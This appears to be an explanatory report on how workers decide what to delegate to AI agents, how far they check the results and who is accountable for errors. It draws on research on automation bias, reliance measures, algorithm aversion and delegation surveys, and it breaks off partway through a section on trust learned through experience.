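# Trust and accountability when workers delegate to AI systems

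## Trust, reliance and accountability in delegated work

Delegation means giving another person or system a task and some authority to decide how to do it. Office workers used to delegate to colleagues, subordinates or contractors. Workers now also delegate to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps and can take actions such as editing files or sending messages. Researchers who study this kind of delegation examine how people decide what to hand over, how closely they check the results, and who answers for mistakes. They draw on the psychology of automation, the economics of organisations and newer experiments on AI advice.

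A company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, finds the matching purchase order, compares quantities and prices, and prepares a payment. If the price is off by more than a few per cent, the agent stops and sends a permission request, which asks a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. At the end of the day, a manager opens the list of payments. She approves most of them after a glance and occasionally escalates an odd one, which means sending it to the purchasing department for further review.

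### Trust and reliance

A manager's trust in an AI agent is her expectation that it will do what the job needs when the outcome is uncertain. She relies on the agent when she accepts its output, uses it or leaves it unchecked. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that research on AI advice still draws on, distinguishes the two by treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In its account, beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow.

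Reliance can depend heavily on circumstances as well as trust. A manager with 300 payments due by five o'clock may approve the list despite doubting the agent, and a manager who thinks highly of the agent may still check one payment because she knows the supplier. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but follows the advice because it is the best option available.

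In the experiment behind *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how far they relied on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A company that surveyed its staff about their trust in the invoice agent would therefore learn relatively little about how they handle its payments.

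### Responsibility, accountability and the right to approve

Responsibility is the duty to see a task through properly. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The manager has both, because she must get suppliers paid correctly and the finance director can require her to explain any payment she approved. A person can also be responsible without being accountable. The engineer who set the agent's price margin is responsible for that setting, but perhaps nobody will ever ask him to justify it.

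Suppose an AI agent pays a supplier twice. A manager approved the second payment, an engineer configured the agent, a vendor sold it, and a purchasing clerk had entered the order under two numbers. Accountability is unclear if these people do not know who answers for the error, or disagree about it. Mateescu observes in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) that delegation in organisations redistributes responsibility without removing it, which leaves open who is then responsible.

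The manager's personal exposure is a separate quantity, equal to the loss she expects to suffer from a mistake divided by the organisation's loss. If a double payment costs the company €1,000 and she expects it to cost her €2,000 in lost bonus, her exposure is 2. If she expects only a mild reprimand from the director, her exposure is close to zero.

Her signature gives her the right to stop any payment. Whether it gives her control is another matter, and economists had a theory of the gap long before AI agents. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and the effective control over decisions real authority. In their model a superior and a subordinate can each investigate which of several projects is worth doing. With probability *E* the superior learns enough to choose for herself, at a cost in time *g*(*E*) that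 climbs as *E* grows. With probability *e* the subordinate learns enough to make a proposal. *B* is the superior's gain from her own best choice, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of *B* she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Her expected payoff is

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*).

The middle term covers the cases where the superior rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal. If she has not investigated, she does best to accept it, because overruling it blindly would probably make things worse. If *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, she has formal authority over every case but decides only 10 in 100 herself. The subordinate in effect decides 81, and in the other 9 neither of them knows enough to act.

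In the same model, the value of a little more checking is (1 − *αe*)·*B*. If *αe* rises from 0.5 to 0.95, because the subordinate has become more capable or better aligned with the manager's aims, that value falls to a tenth of what it was. So a manager may stop reading a good agent's payments because her time is more useful elsewhere, not because she is lazy. Overload also reduces checking, and a superior responsible for too many decisions endorses some bad ones for lack of time.

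Two parts of the theory apply poorly to software. Aghion and Tirole assume that a subordinate who has learned nothing would rather admit it than guess. Language models can't be relied on to do this. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that these models can present fabrications in the same fluent, confident language as facts. Much of the theory also concerns initiative, the extra effort people put in when their boss is less likely to overrule them. An invoice agent has no obvious counterpart to this effort.

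What Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation applies to AI systems too. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior reviews the decision afterwards and reverses it only when the loss is larger than the cost of reversing it. For invoices, the company would let payments go through and audit them each week. This works to the extent that the company can get its money back.

### From cockpit aids to agents

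The vocabulary of trust in machines comes from the supervision of automated equipment. Lee and See credit Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994) with the idea that trust should correspond to what the equipment can do. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse and disuse. Use is a person's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring or poor decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. When the events a system looks for are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent and a detector wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, staff will open about 50 false alarms for each real fraud, and many will stop opening them.

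Their last category, abuse, concerns designers and managers rather than operators. Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. The invoice manager's sign-off could easily be one of these leftover tasks.

Lee and See (2004) described cases of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See proposed better trust calibration, which means matching a person's trust to what the system can do on the task in question. This may require more trust or less. They also defined resolution, which is good when large differences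 in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, which is high when a person's trust depends on the particular function. A manager who trusts the invoice agent equally on routine domestic bills and on credit notes in foreign currencies may have the wrong level of trust for both, even if it is right on average.

The research moved from cockpits and control rooms to software that gives advice. Researchers there have focused on automation bias, in which people rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. The bias can produce an omission error, such as missing a duplicate invoice because the system did not flag it, or a commission error, such as paying a bill because the system wrongly recommended it. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, note that most studies of the bias came from aviation and medicine, and they studied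 it in personnel selection, using a dashboard that helps preselect job applicants. They also insist that passively approving automated output does not amount to human oversight. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, experiments on AI advice multiplied from about 2020 and typically used a model that predicts a single label, such as whether a borrower will default.

Mateescu distinguishes assistive systems, which support a decision but leave the action to the person, from agentic systems, which act on the person's behalf over long chains of activity. For example, Microsoft's Copilot Actions can book a restaurant or buy tickets while the user does something else. Mateescu calls this background delegation. It leaves the user further from the work than the *Royal Majesty*'s crew, who were on the bridge.

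### Grading reliance

Overreliance is relying on a system where it performs worse than the alternative, and underreliance is not relying on it where it performs better. These definitions require a standard for comparing performance, and researchers have used two.

Most experiments grade reliance by outcome, counting it as appropriate if the person accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) object that nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the result is in. They also object that the same decision on the same evidence can be graded differently, as when two loan applications have identical details but one borrower repays and the other defaults. They propose grading by strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate if the person had reason to expect the system to do better than they would. In their example, a person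 who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and has an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is appropriate by this standard, even if its answer turns out to be wrong.

The expectation can draw on knowledge of when a system errs as well as on its track record. Experienced photographers leave a camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow, because they know it exposes snow incorrectly. A manager who knows that the invoice agent seldom approves a bad bill but often holds up a good one might let its approvals through and spend her time on the bills it stops. But someone has to know how accurate both parties are on that kind of case. People who misjudge their own accuracy can get poor results from a sensible-looking strategy, as Fok and Weld concede. Outcome grading needs only an answer key, which probably explains why it is so common in laboratory work, though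 strategy grading seems fairer for judging a worker's conduct.

Outcome grading also doesn't show whether a person who accepts correct advice recognised that it was correct or already held the same view. To separate these cases, Schemmer and colleagues ask for a first answer, show the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. They exclude cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because reliance can't be observed there, and calculate two ratios from the rest. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

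Suppose the manager judges 100 invoices as payable or not, sees the agent's verdict on each, and answers again. In 30 cases they disagree.

| Her first answer | Agent's advice | Her final answer | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 6 |

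Her relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. She gained 15 right answers and lost 6 because of the advice.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two cruder measures that would miss most of this. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the system's. Here it is 91%, if she keeps her answer whenever the system agrees with her. She already had the same answer in 70 of those cases, so the figure makes her look more deferential than she was. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which she adopted the system's answer. Here it is 21 out of 30, or 70%, but it doesn't measure whether she was right to switch.

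If both were right in 60 of the 70 agreed cases and wrong in the other 10, the manager alone would score 70, the agent alone 80, and the two together 79. The pair's score is lower than the agent's, which suggests she relied on the agent too little. But she made more errors by accepting bad advice (6) than by refusing good advice (5), which suggests she relied on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published experiments and traced it to a definition of reliance that mixes how often a person follows the AI in disagreements with how well the person chooses when to follow it.

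They separate the two by calculating what an ideal decision-maker would score with the same number of switches. If the invoices contain enough information to tell good advice from bad, the manager could place her 21 switches perfectly, taking all 20 good pieces of advice and one bad one, and score 89. She would score 90 with the ideal number, 20. She therefore loses one point by switching too often and ten by switching in the wrong places, so telling her to trust the agent less would help little, and she needs a better way of spotting its mistakes.

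Real participants can do worse at this than the invented manager. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions with advice from one or more AI models, each right 70% of the time. In the groups with a single AI, the results by task were:

| Task | Final answers matching the AI | Switched when the AI was right | Held firm when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
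| Income above $50,000 | 86% | 59% | 49% |
| Reoffending within two years | 80% | 36% | 73% |
| Wanting a second date | 82% | 42% | 56% |

The agreement figures hardly differ, but the ratios show that people deferred to the AI far more readily on income than on reoffending. The last two columns show that on dating, people switched to right advice 42% of the time and to wrong advice 44% of the time, so they did not distinguish between the two. On income, the figures were 59% and 51%. The groups were small (26 to 30 people), and individuals varied widely. Still, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar weakness, with participants overriding wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when the AI gave no explanation and 37.7% when it gave one.

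These findings are mostly about people who are new to the work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. An accounts manager with ten years' experience may be much better at spotting a bad match, and may also care more about the result.

### Why agents are harder to grade

The two-answer experiment requires people to give their own answer before they see the AI's, and no accounts department works that way. The manager does not match 100 invoices herself before she opens the agent's list, because there would then be little point in having the agent. Without her first answer, nobody can tell whether she changed her mind, already agreed with the agent, or approved without checking. All but two of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used some version of this design, so the best-developed measures of reliance depend on a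 step that delegation removes.

Ibrahim and colleagues, writing about language models in general, give other reasons why the measures fail. Agreement and switching require a definite moment of decision, but people work with a language model over many exchanges, and it may influence them through how it framed the problem early on. The measures also require an answer that is either right or wrong. A draft contract can be sound in one clause and mistaken in the next, and career advice or a piece of writing may have no correct answer.

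An agent also makes choices that it never presents as advice. An invoice agent, for example, decides which supplier record to open, whether a 2% price difference matters, and whether to write to the supplier about it. The manager sees the resulting payment, which can look normal even if the agent made a mistake early on.

How much a manager can learn by checking an agent's work depends on how hard it is to check. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their example of a maze, following a path the AI has drawn is much faster than finding one, but a faulty path does not prove that no good one exists. Similarly, when an agent matches invoices to purchase orders, the manager can confirm a match in seconds if the agent displays the two side by side, but if it reports that no order exists, she has to search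 for one herself.

Researchers have begun to measure reliance without asking people for their own answer first. Kupfer and colleagues recorded how intensively people examined the data behind the dashboard, and found that more checking was associated with better choices of applicant. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much people edit a model's draft before using it, tracking whether they verify its claims, and planting errors in controlled studies to see who catches them. A company could run a similar test by planting a few false invoices.

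However, effort is an imperfect measure of good judgement. Under strategy grading, a manager who never opens routine bills under €50 may be relying on the agent appropriately, and reading every line of them may be a waste of time. That depends on the agent's error rate on such bills, which the company can learn only if someone checks some of them.

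## How workers decide which tasks to hand over

A worker with an AI agent has to decide which tasks to give it and which of its results to check. A simple cost model shows how these decisions can depend on who bears the consequences of mistakes. The model uses invented numbers, and few people reason this explicitly, but surveys and experiments support some of its predictions.

### A cost model

Suppose an accounts manager has to prepare a monthly forecast of the cash leaving her company. She can do it herself, hand it to an AI agent and check the result, or hand it over and send the result on unchecked. Doing it herself takes time worth €60, and her errors cost another €40 on average. The agent gets the forecast wrong 5% of the time and a wrong forecast costs the company €1,000, so the expected loss without checking is €50. Checking takes time worth €20 and catches 80% of the errors, which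 reduces the expected loss to €10.

The manager's own costs depend on *s*, her personal exposure to the agent's mistakes.

| Option | Cost to the company | Cost to the manager | If *s* = 0.2 | If *s* = 1 | If *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it herself | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hand it over and check | 30 | 20 + 10*s* | 22 | 30 | 120 |
| Hand it over unchecked | 50 | 50*s* | 10 | 50 | 500 |

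She leaves the forecast unchecked if her exposure is below 0.5, because 50*s* is then less than 20 + 10*s*. Between 0.5 and 8, she checks it. Above 8, she does the work herself, because the errors she would miss when checking would cost her more than the €80 she saves by delegating.

The company always does best when the worker hands the forecast over to the AI and checks the result. This costs the company €30, compared with €50 if she skips the check and €100 if she makes the forecast herself. With these numbers, a company loses more per task by frightening staff into keeping their work than by penalising them too lightly to make them check.

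At an exposure of 8, a €1,000 error by the agent costs her €8,000, which is possible if she could lose her job or a professional licence. But the model assumes that she bears the full cost of her own errors, whatever *s* is. If *s* applied equally to her own errors and the agent's, doing the forecast would cost her 60 + 40*s*, which is more than 20 + 10*s* at every level of exposure, so she would never keep the task. A general fear of blame is therefore not enough to make her keep it unless she expects much worse treatment for the agent's mistake than for one of her own.

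The model omits several things that matter to people at work. The manager may take pride in her forecasts, or need the practice to learn or keep a skill. If she loses the skill, she will probably catch fewer than 80% of the agent's errors. She may also be wrong about the error rate. If she believes the agent errs 20% of the time, she keeps the task at any exposure above 2. If she believes it errs 0.5% of the time, she checks its work only if her exposure is above 5.

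### What people say they would delegate

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that four factors explain what people are willing to delegate:

- **Motivation** is how much a person enjoys the task, wants to master it and thinks it valuable.
- **Difficulty** is the effort, training, creativity and social skill the task takes, and how far the person doubts that a human can do it.
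- **Risk** is how easily the task could fail, how much harm a failure would do, and whether someone must answer for it.
- **Trust** is the person's view of the AI's ability, of whether it will act in their interests, and of whether they need to understand its reasons.

The cost model includes parts of difficulty, risk and trust, but nothing for motivation.

To test the framework, Lubars and Tan drew up 100 tasks, such as jury duty and cleaning the house, and collected 1,000 responses from Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person rated one task on difficulty, risk and trust, then chose how much AI they wanted: none, an AI that assists, an AI that leads and asks for confirmation, or full automation. Half imagined doing the task themselves and also rated their motivation, while the other half imagined asking an expert to do it.

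The most common choice was an AI that assists. Few people chose full automation, and it was not the average preference for any task. The correlations below show how strongly people's ratings were associated with wanting more AI.

| Rating | Doing the task oneself | Asking an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's ability | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Trust that the AI will protect one's interests | 0.48 | 0.52 |
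| The task needs social skills | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| The task needs creativity | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Someone must be held accountable for failure | Not significant | −0.12* |
| The task is enjoyable or meaningful | −0.10* | Not asked |

*Not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Lubars and Tan found that trust in the AI's ability best predicted how willing people were to hand over a task, which is consistent with people caring about the error rate. People mostly wanted less AI for tasks that needed creativity or social skill, perhaps because they thought machines were bad at such tasks. Lubars and Tan had expected people to hand over difficult tasks more readily.

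The survey was a poor test of the cost model, so its weak result for accountability is little evidence against the model. People rated the statement that "someone needs to be held accountable", and they could agree while expecting somebody else to take the blame. Also, in the model, a worker behaves the same way at an exposure of 1 as at 7, so a correlation could easily miss an effect that appears only at the extremes.

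Some individual tasks suggest that motivation matters more than its overall correlation implies. People wanted much less AI for reading bedtime stories to their child (1.8 on the four-point scale) than for scheduling an important business meeting (3.0), although they considered the meeting riskier and trusted the AI's ability almost equally on both. They rated reading the stories as far more enjoyable and meaningful. But at most five people rated each task in each version of the survey, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

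The 2019 respondents had to imagine most of the AI they rated. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had all used AI, more than half of them daily. Each person read one scenario from each of nine areas of life and rated how much of the task they would want an AI agent to do, from none (0) to all (4).

| Area of life | Average preference |
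|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Work ranked sixth for willingness to delegate, and people wanted the agent to do everything in only 11% of the workplace ratings. But the five workplace scenarios were expense claims, job applications, hiring, security monitoring and messages about matters such as performance reviews and pay. Wheeler and colleagues classed drafting emails, summarising meetings and scheduling appointments as communication, and coding as learning. Much ordinary office work therefore falls in the areas where people were most willing to delegate.

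Trust was again the strongest predictor. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust in the agent (on a five-point scale) was associated with 0.47 more points of desired automation. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task (0.16 points) or expected it to save them money (0.07 for each point on the scale). They wanted slightly less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling (0.08 per point). Concern about privacy made no measurable difference after controlling for the other factors.

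Trust may look more important in these surveys than it is. Each survey measured trust and delegation in the same sitting, so a person who simply likes AI could rate both highly. Wheeler and colleagues also did not ask who would answer for a mistake, so their survey can't measure the effect of personal exposure.

Wheeler and colleagues asked people who wanted at least some automation how the agent should do the task. About 48% of the usable answers said it should do the work itself, 66% asked for help or collaboration, and 26% asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers call this bounded autonomy and see it as a recurring preference. Yet only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override. Some people may take that right for granted, but others may not think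 about checking until something goes wrong.

Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues that covered 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with an AI agent, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

### What product managers keep

The best evidence on accountability comes from people describing their own jobs. Product managers decide what software should do and coordinate the people who build it, so they were delegating work before AI. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler et al., 2025) studied product managers at Microsoft between April and June 2025. The researchers emailed a survey to 5,111 of them in one division, and 885 (17%) completed it. Of these, 731 let the researchers see data on their job and use of AI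 tools, and 15 gave interviews of about half an hour.

Among those who did not manage other people, 62% said they used generative AI daily or almost daily. They used it mostly for writing:

| Task | Share using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Drafting or refining documents | 73% |
| Summarising documents | 52% |
| Brainstorming | 35% |
| Emails and external communications | 33% |
| User research or data analysis | 22% |
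| Prototypes and code | 12% |
| Learning a new skill | 9% |

People's reported frequency of use correlated at only 0.37 with the number of queries in the logs of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the self-reports are a rough guide to actual use. Most people (81%) agreed that AI often saved them time, but 56% said their work took no less effort. One person wrote that using AI felt like asking "an incompetent assistant to do my job badly".

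Participants readily handed over tasks that carried little accountability, but hesitated over work such as product specifications and journey maps, which set out how a customer moves through a product. Several said they would still face the consequences of work they delegated. One, who had given AI a newsletter that still went out under their own name, said of the AI, "it's now responsible but I am still accountable". Another, whose job carried a risk of spreading incorrect information, could not trust an AI's output without a quick way to check it.

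That remark about validation suggests that people can keep a task even when their exposure is below 8. Suppose the accounts manager could check the agent's forecast only by redoing most of it, at a cost of €90 instead of €20. Checking would then never be her cheapest option. She would send the forecast unchecked if her exposure were below 2, and do it herself if her exposure were higher. A product specification may be similar, because a reader has to know the customers and the earlier decisions to see what is wrong with it.

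However, product managers did use AI for some high-accountability work. One used it to turn brainstorming notes into requirements for a specification. Most of those who managed staff had used it to support performance evaluations, for instance by summarising colleagues' feedback or rephrasing their own. They seem to have given the AI some of the drafting and kept the judgement for themselves. In the cost model, this looks more like handing over a task and checking the result than like keeping the task.

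Careless delegation also moved work onto colleagues. One participant described improving contributions that teammates had "very clearly" produced with AI and not revised. The cost model includes the harm an unchecked error does to the worker or the organisation, but not the time a colleague spends repairing it. A worker whose teammates quietly fix her documents may face very little personal risk from her errors.

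Ulloa and colleagues found that some product managers give accountability as a reason for keeping a task. The study looked for themes in what people said. It did not count how many kept a task because of accountability, or vary accountability to see whether delegation changed, so it does not show that accountability determines what product managers do.

Microsoft is also an unusual workplace to study because it sells AI tools and encourages its employees to use them. One in four of the managers reported pressure from leadership to use AI more, and one participant felt there was "no choice". Where an employer expects people to use AI, a worker who does a task by hand may look out of date. The same product managers might well do more of their work themselves at a company that was indifferent to AI.

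### Professional identity

Some product managers kept tasks because the work was part of who they were. A former journalist would not "dilute" a personal voice with AI. Another took pride in writing as a craft and said of AI-written text, "It's not my craft anymore." People with these views were often happy to delegate formatting, reminders and meeting summaries. One wanted AI to handle status updates and leave specifications and strategy to people.

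A worker's pride in a task can change her decision even when she is right about the costs. If the accounts manager would give up €50 to write the forecast herself, doing it in effect costs her €50 instead of €100, and she keeps the task at any exposure above 3. The company may see this as waste, but it may also gain a benefit the model doesn't count if writing her own forecasts helps her know the business better.

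In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, identity did not predict how much automation people wanted, which appears to contradict this. But they asked how far the *results* of a task affected a person's "long-term well-being or identity", whereas the former journalist cared about doing the writing. The question about a less fulfilling life is closer to that concern, and answers to it did predict a preference for less automation, although the effect was only about a sixth as large as that of trust.

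Identity and accountability are hard to separate in the Microsoft study. Writing a specification is both central to a product manager's role and risky to get wrong, so a manager who keeps the task could be doing so because she likes being good at it or because she fears the consequences of a mistake. The difference matters to an employer because clearer rules about blame might persuade her to delegate if she is afraid, but would do little if she enjoys doing the work well.

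Delegation does not always threaten a person's sense of self. One participant, who described having a neurodivergent brain, felt less overwhelmed when using AI and had more room for personal strengths. Others worried about the effect on skills. One feared that product managers would stop building "product judgment" if AI systems ended up communicating with each other. Future employers would bear part of that loss, and a worker facing a deadline has little reason to consider it.

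Teams also influence which tasks feel acceptable to hand over. One participant's leaders still expected handwritten-style notes from meetings that Copilot could summarise, and another participant felt discouraged by "anti-AI" colleagues. Both workers had a reason unrelated to the AI's error rate to keep doing a task themselves.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Long before language models, psychologists asked whether people choose sensibly between their own judgement and a machine's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which a statistical model predicted outcomes better than people did. In the first, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done. Before the paid round, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves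 and then saw the true results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, a reluctance they called algorithm aversion. Across the five studies, 83% of people who saw both the model's and the human forecasts saw the model do better, yet people who saw both were among the least likely to bet on the model. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people with no practice round and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. People who had seen only their own errors did not lose significant confidence in themselves. The reluctance cost people money, since the model would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts.

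*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people were more willing to use a model's forecasts when they could change them. In one experiment, participants forecast 20 high-school students' results on a maths test. They were told that a model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and chose between the model and their own judgement. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Those allowed to adjust by up to 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 4.7 on average. In a later experiment, lowering the limit on adjustments made no difference to how many chose the model.

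People apparently wanted at least a small say over the result. A permission request gives a worker a similar say over an AI agent, and may make her more willing to delegate even if she doesn't use it to catch errors. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she may value formal authority even when she seldom exercises real authority.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite of aversion: lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included making numerical estimates about an image and forecasting which songs would be popular. The preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who made forecasts regularly. The paper found that these professionals were less accurate because they relied less on the advice.

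The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with another person, while Dietvorst and colleagues mostly compared it with the participant, who had often just watched it make mistakes. A worker deciding whether to delegate her own task is usually closer to the second situation. (How her willingness changes as she gains experience with an agent is a separate question.)

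Since 2025, researchers have largely stopped asking whether people like or dislike algorithms in general. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred the human, which is why a patient may choose a doctor over a more accurate system for detecting skin cancer. This suggests that workers would more readily hand over sorting invoices than answering a supplier upset about a late payment.

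*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumer research covering 76,142 people, found a small average aversion to AI, equal to about a fifth of a standard deviation. It attributes much of the resistance in earlier work to context and research methods, and describes consumers' responses as changing quickly. However, consumers usually encounter AI that someone else has chosen to use, while a worker who can save an hour by delegating has a different reason to use it. *In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not.

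Economic experiments, in which people's choices affect their pay, come closer to testing the cost model. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed those published since 2020 and concluded that people neither uniformly distrust algorithms nor uniformly defer to them. In one of the reviewed studies, Chevrier and colleagues (2024) found that people based their decisions to delegate mainly on the payoff they expected, and less on how often the algorithm erred or how large its errors were. This is roughly how the accounts manager behaves in the model.

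In other experiments, people got the comparison wrong. Irlenbusch, Dargnies and colleagues (2026) found that managers often failed to delegate hiring decisions to a better algorithm because they overestimated their own recruiting ability. Explaining how the algorithm weighed each applicant's characteristics did not make people more willing to accept it, but showing managers their own errors made them delegate more. If the accounts manager thinks her errors cost €10 when they cost €40, she will keep the forecast at any exposure above 5, and more information about the agent would not correct her mistake.

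Newer work also finds that people want to keep control, though this may have little to do with algorithms. Irlenbusch reports that participants in work by Ivanova-Stenzel (2025) underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents demonstrably outperformed them. They seemed reluctant to give up the decision to anyone. Nguyen and Nallaperuma (2026), in *Power Calibration and Delegation in Human–Agentic AI Interaction*, suggest that an agent's autonomy can make users feel either rewarded and trusting or threatened and resistant, depending on how it affects their sense of power. They have not yet tested this idea.

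Irlenbusch's review also contains evidence that a worker may fear the AI's mistakes more than her own, an assumption on which the model's upper threshold depends. Allen and Choudhury (2022) found that experienced workers were more averse to algorithmic advice because they felt more accountable for accepting bad advice. Irlenbusch argues that this aversion can be rational when experts answer for a system they do not fully control. The same sense of accountability might also help explain why the professionals Logg and colleagues studied relied less on advice that would have helped them, although overconfidence could explain that equally well.

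Higher stakes can also lead people to rely more on algorithms. Greiner and colleagues (2026), also in Irlenbusch's review, found that people relied more on algorithmic advice when their pay depended on their performance than when it was fixed. The cost model can explain both results. Under performance pay, a worker's own errors also reduce her pay, so she has a reason to accept help from a system that makes fewer of them. An expert may still have a reason to refuse that help if she expects people to forgive her errors but not the machine's.

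## How permission grows with experience

A worker delegating to an AI agent for the first time can judge it by little except its reputation. After seeing its results for a few weeks, she may let it do more without asking her. Psychologists have long studied this kind of learning in simulated control rooms. Usage records published in 2026 show a similar pattern among software developers, the first group to use agents on a large scale. Experienced users give agents more freedom than new users do, but the records show much less clearly why.

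### How trust is learned

In the cost model, an accounts manager with a personal exposure of 1 stops checking the cash forecast once she believes the agent errs less than 2.5% of the time. Suppose she starts with an estimate of 5%, as if she had already seen one error in 20 forecasts. After 20 more correct forecasts, she has one error in 40, or 2.5%, and checking is barely worth her time. If the next forecast is wrong, she has two errors in 41, and her estimate rises to 4.9%. She would then need 39 correct forecasts in a row to return to 2.5%. One failure can therefore rationally outweigh 20 or more successes, because a failure is more informative when failures are rare.

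People seem to react strongly to a first failure. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of people working with robots, cites an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell most after the first failure and less after later ones. It also cites research in which trust grew through use alone. Alzahrani and colleagues found that participants trusted a robot more after several sessions, although its error rate stayed the same. Kahr and colleagues found that logistics professionals trusted an AI planning system more over time.

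When people find out whether advice was right, they can adjust within a few attempts. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when participants disagreed with a helpful assistant, it persuaded them 80% of the time on the first trial and 95% on the fourth. For an unhelpful assistant, the figure fell from 56% to 35%. But on a final trial the unhelpful assistant still persuaded those who disagreed 61% of the time, even though participants rated it less reliable than the others.

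At work, feedback can be slow or missing. A manager who pays a duplicate invoice may not hear about it for months, and until then she will probably count it as a success. If she stops checking, she won't find the errors that would have changed her mind.

### What one failure changes

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Berlin researchers Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested how good and bad experiences with an automated aid affect how people check it. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the aid named the fault. The students could accept the diagnosis at once or check it by opening the relevant readings, such as tank levels and flow meters. Checking most faults required two to four readings, each visible for 10 seconds.

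In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who had an aid gradually opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening more than 90% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this as efficient, since participants had learned which readings were decisive. Even so, 18 of them accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed, apparently without taking in what the readings meant.

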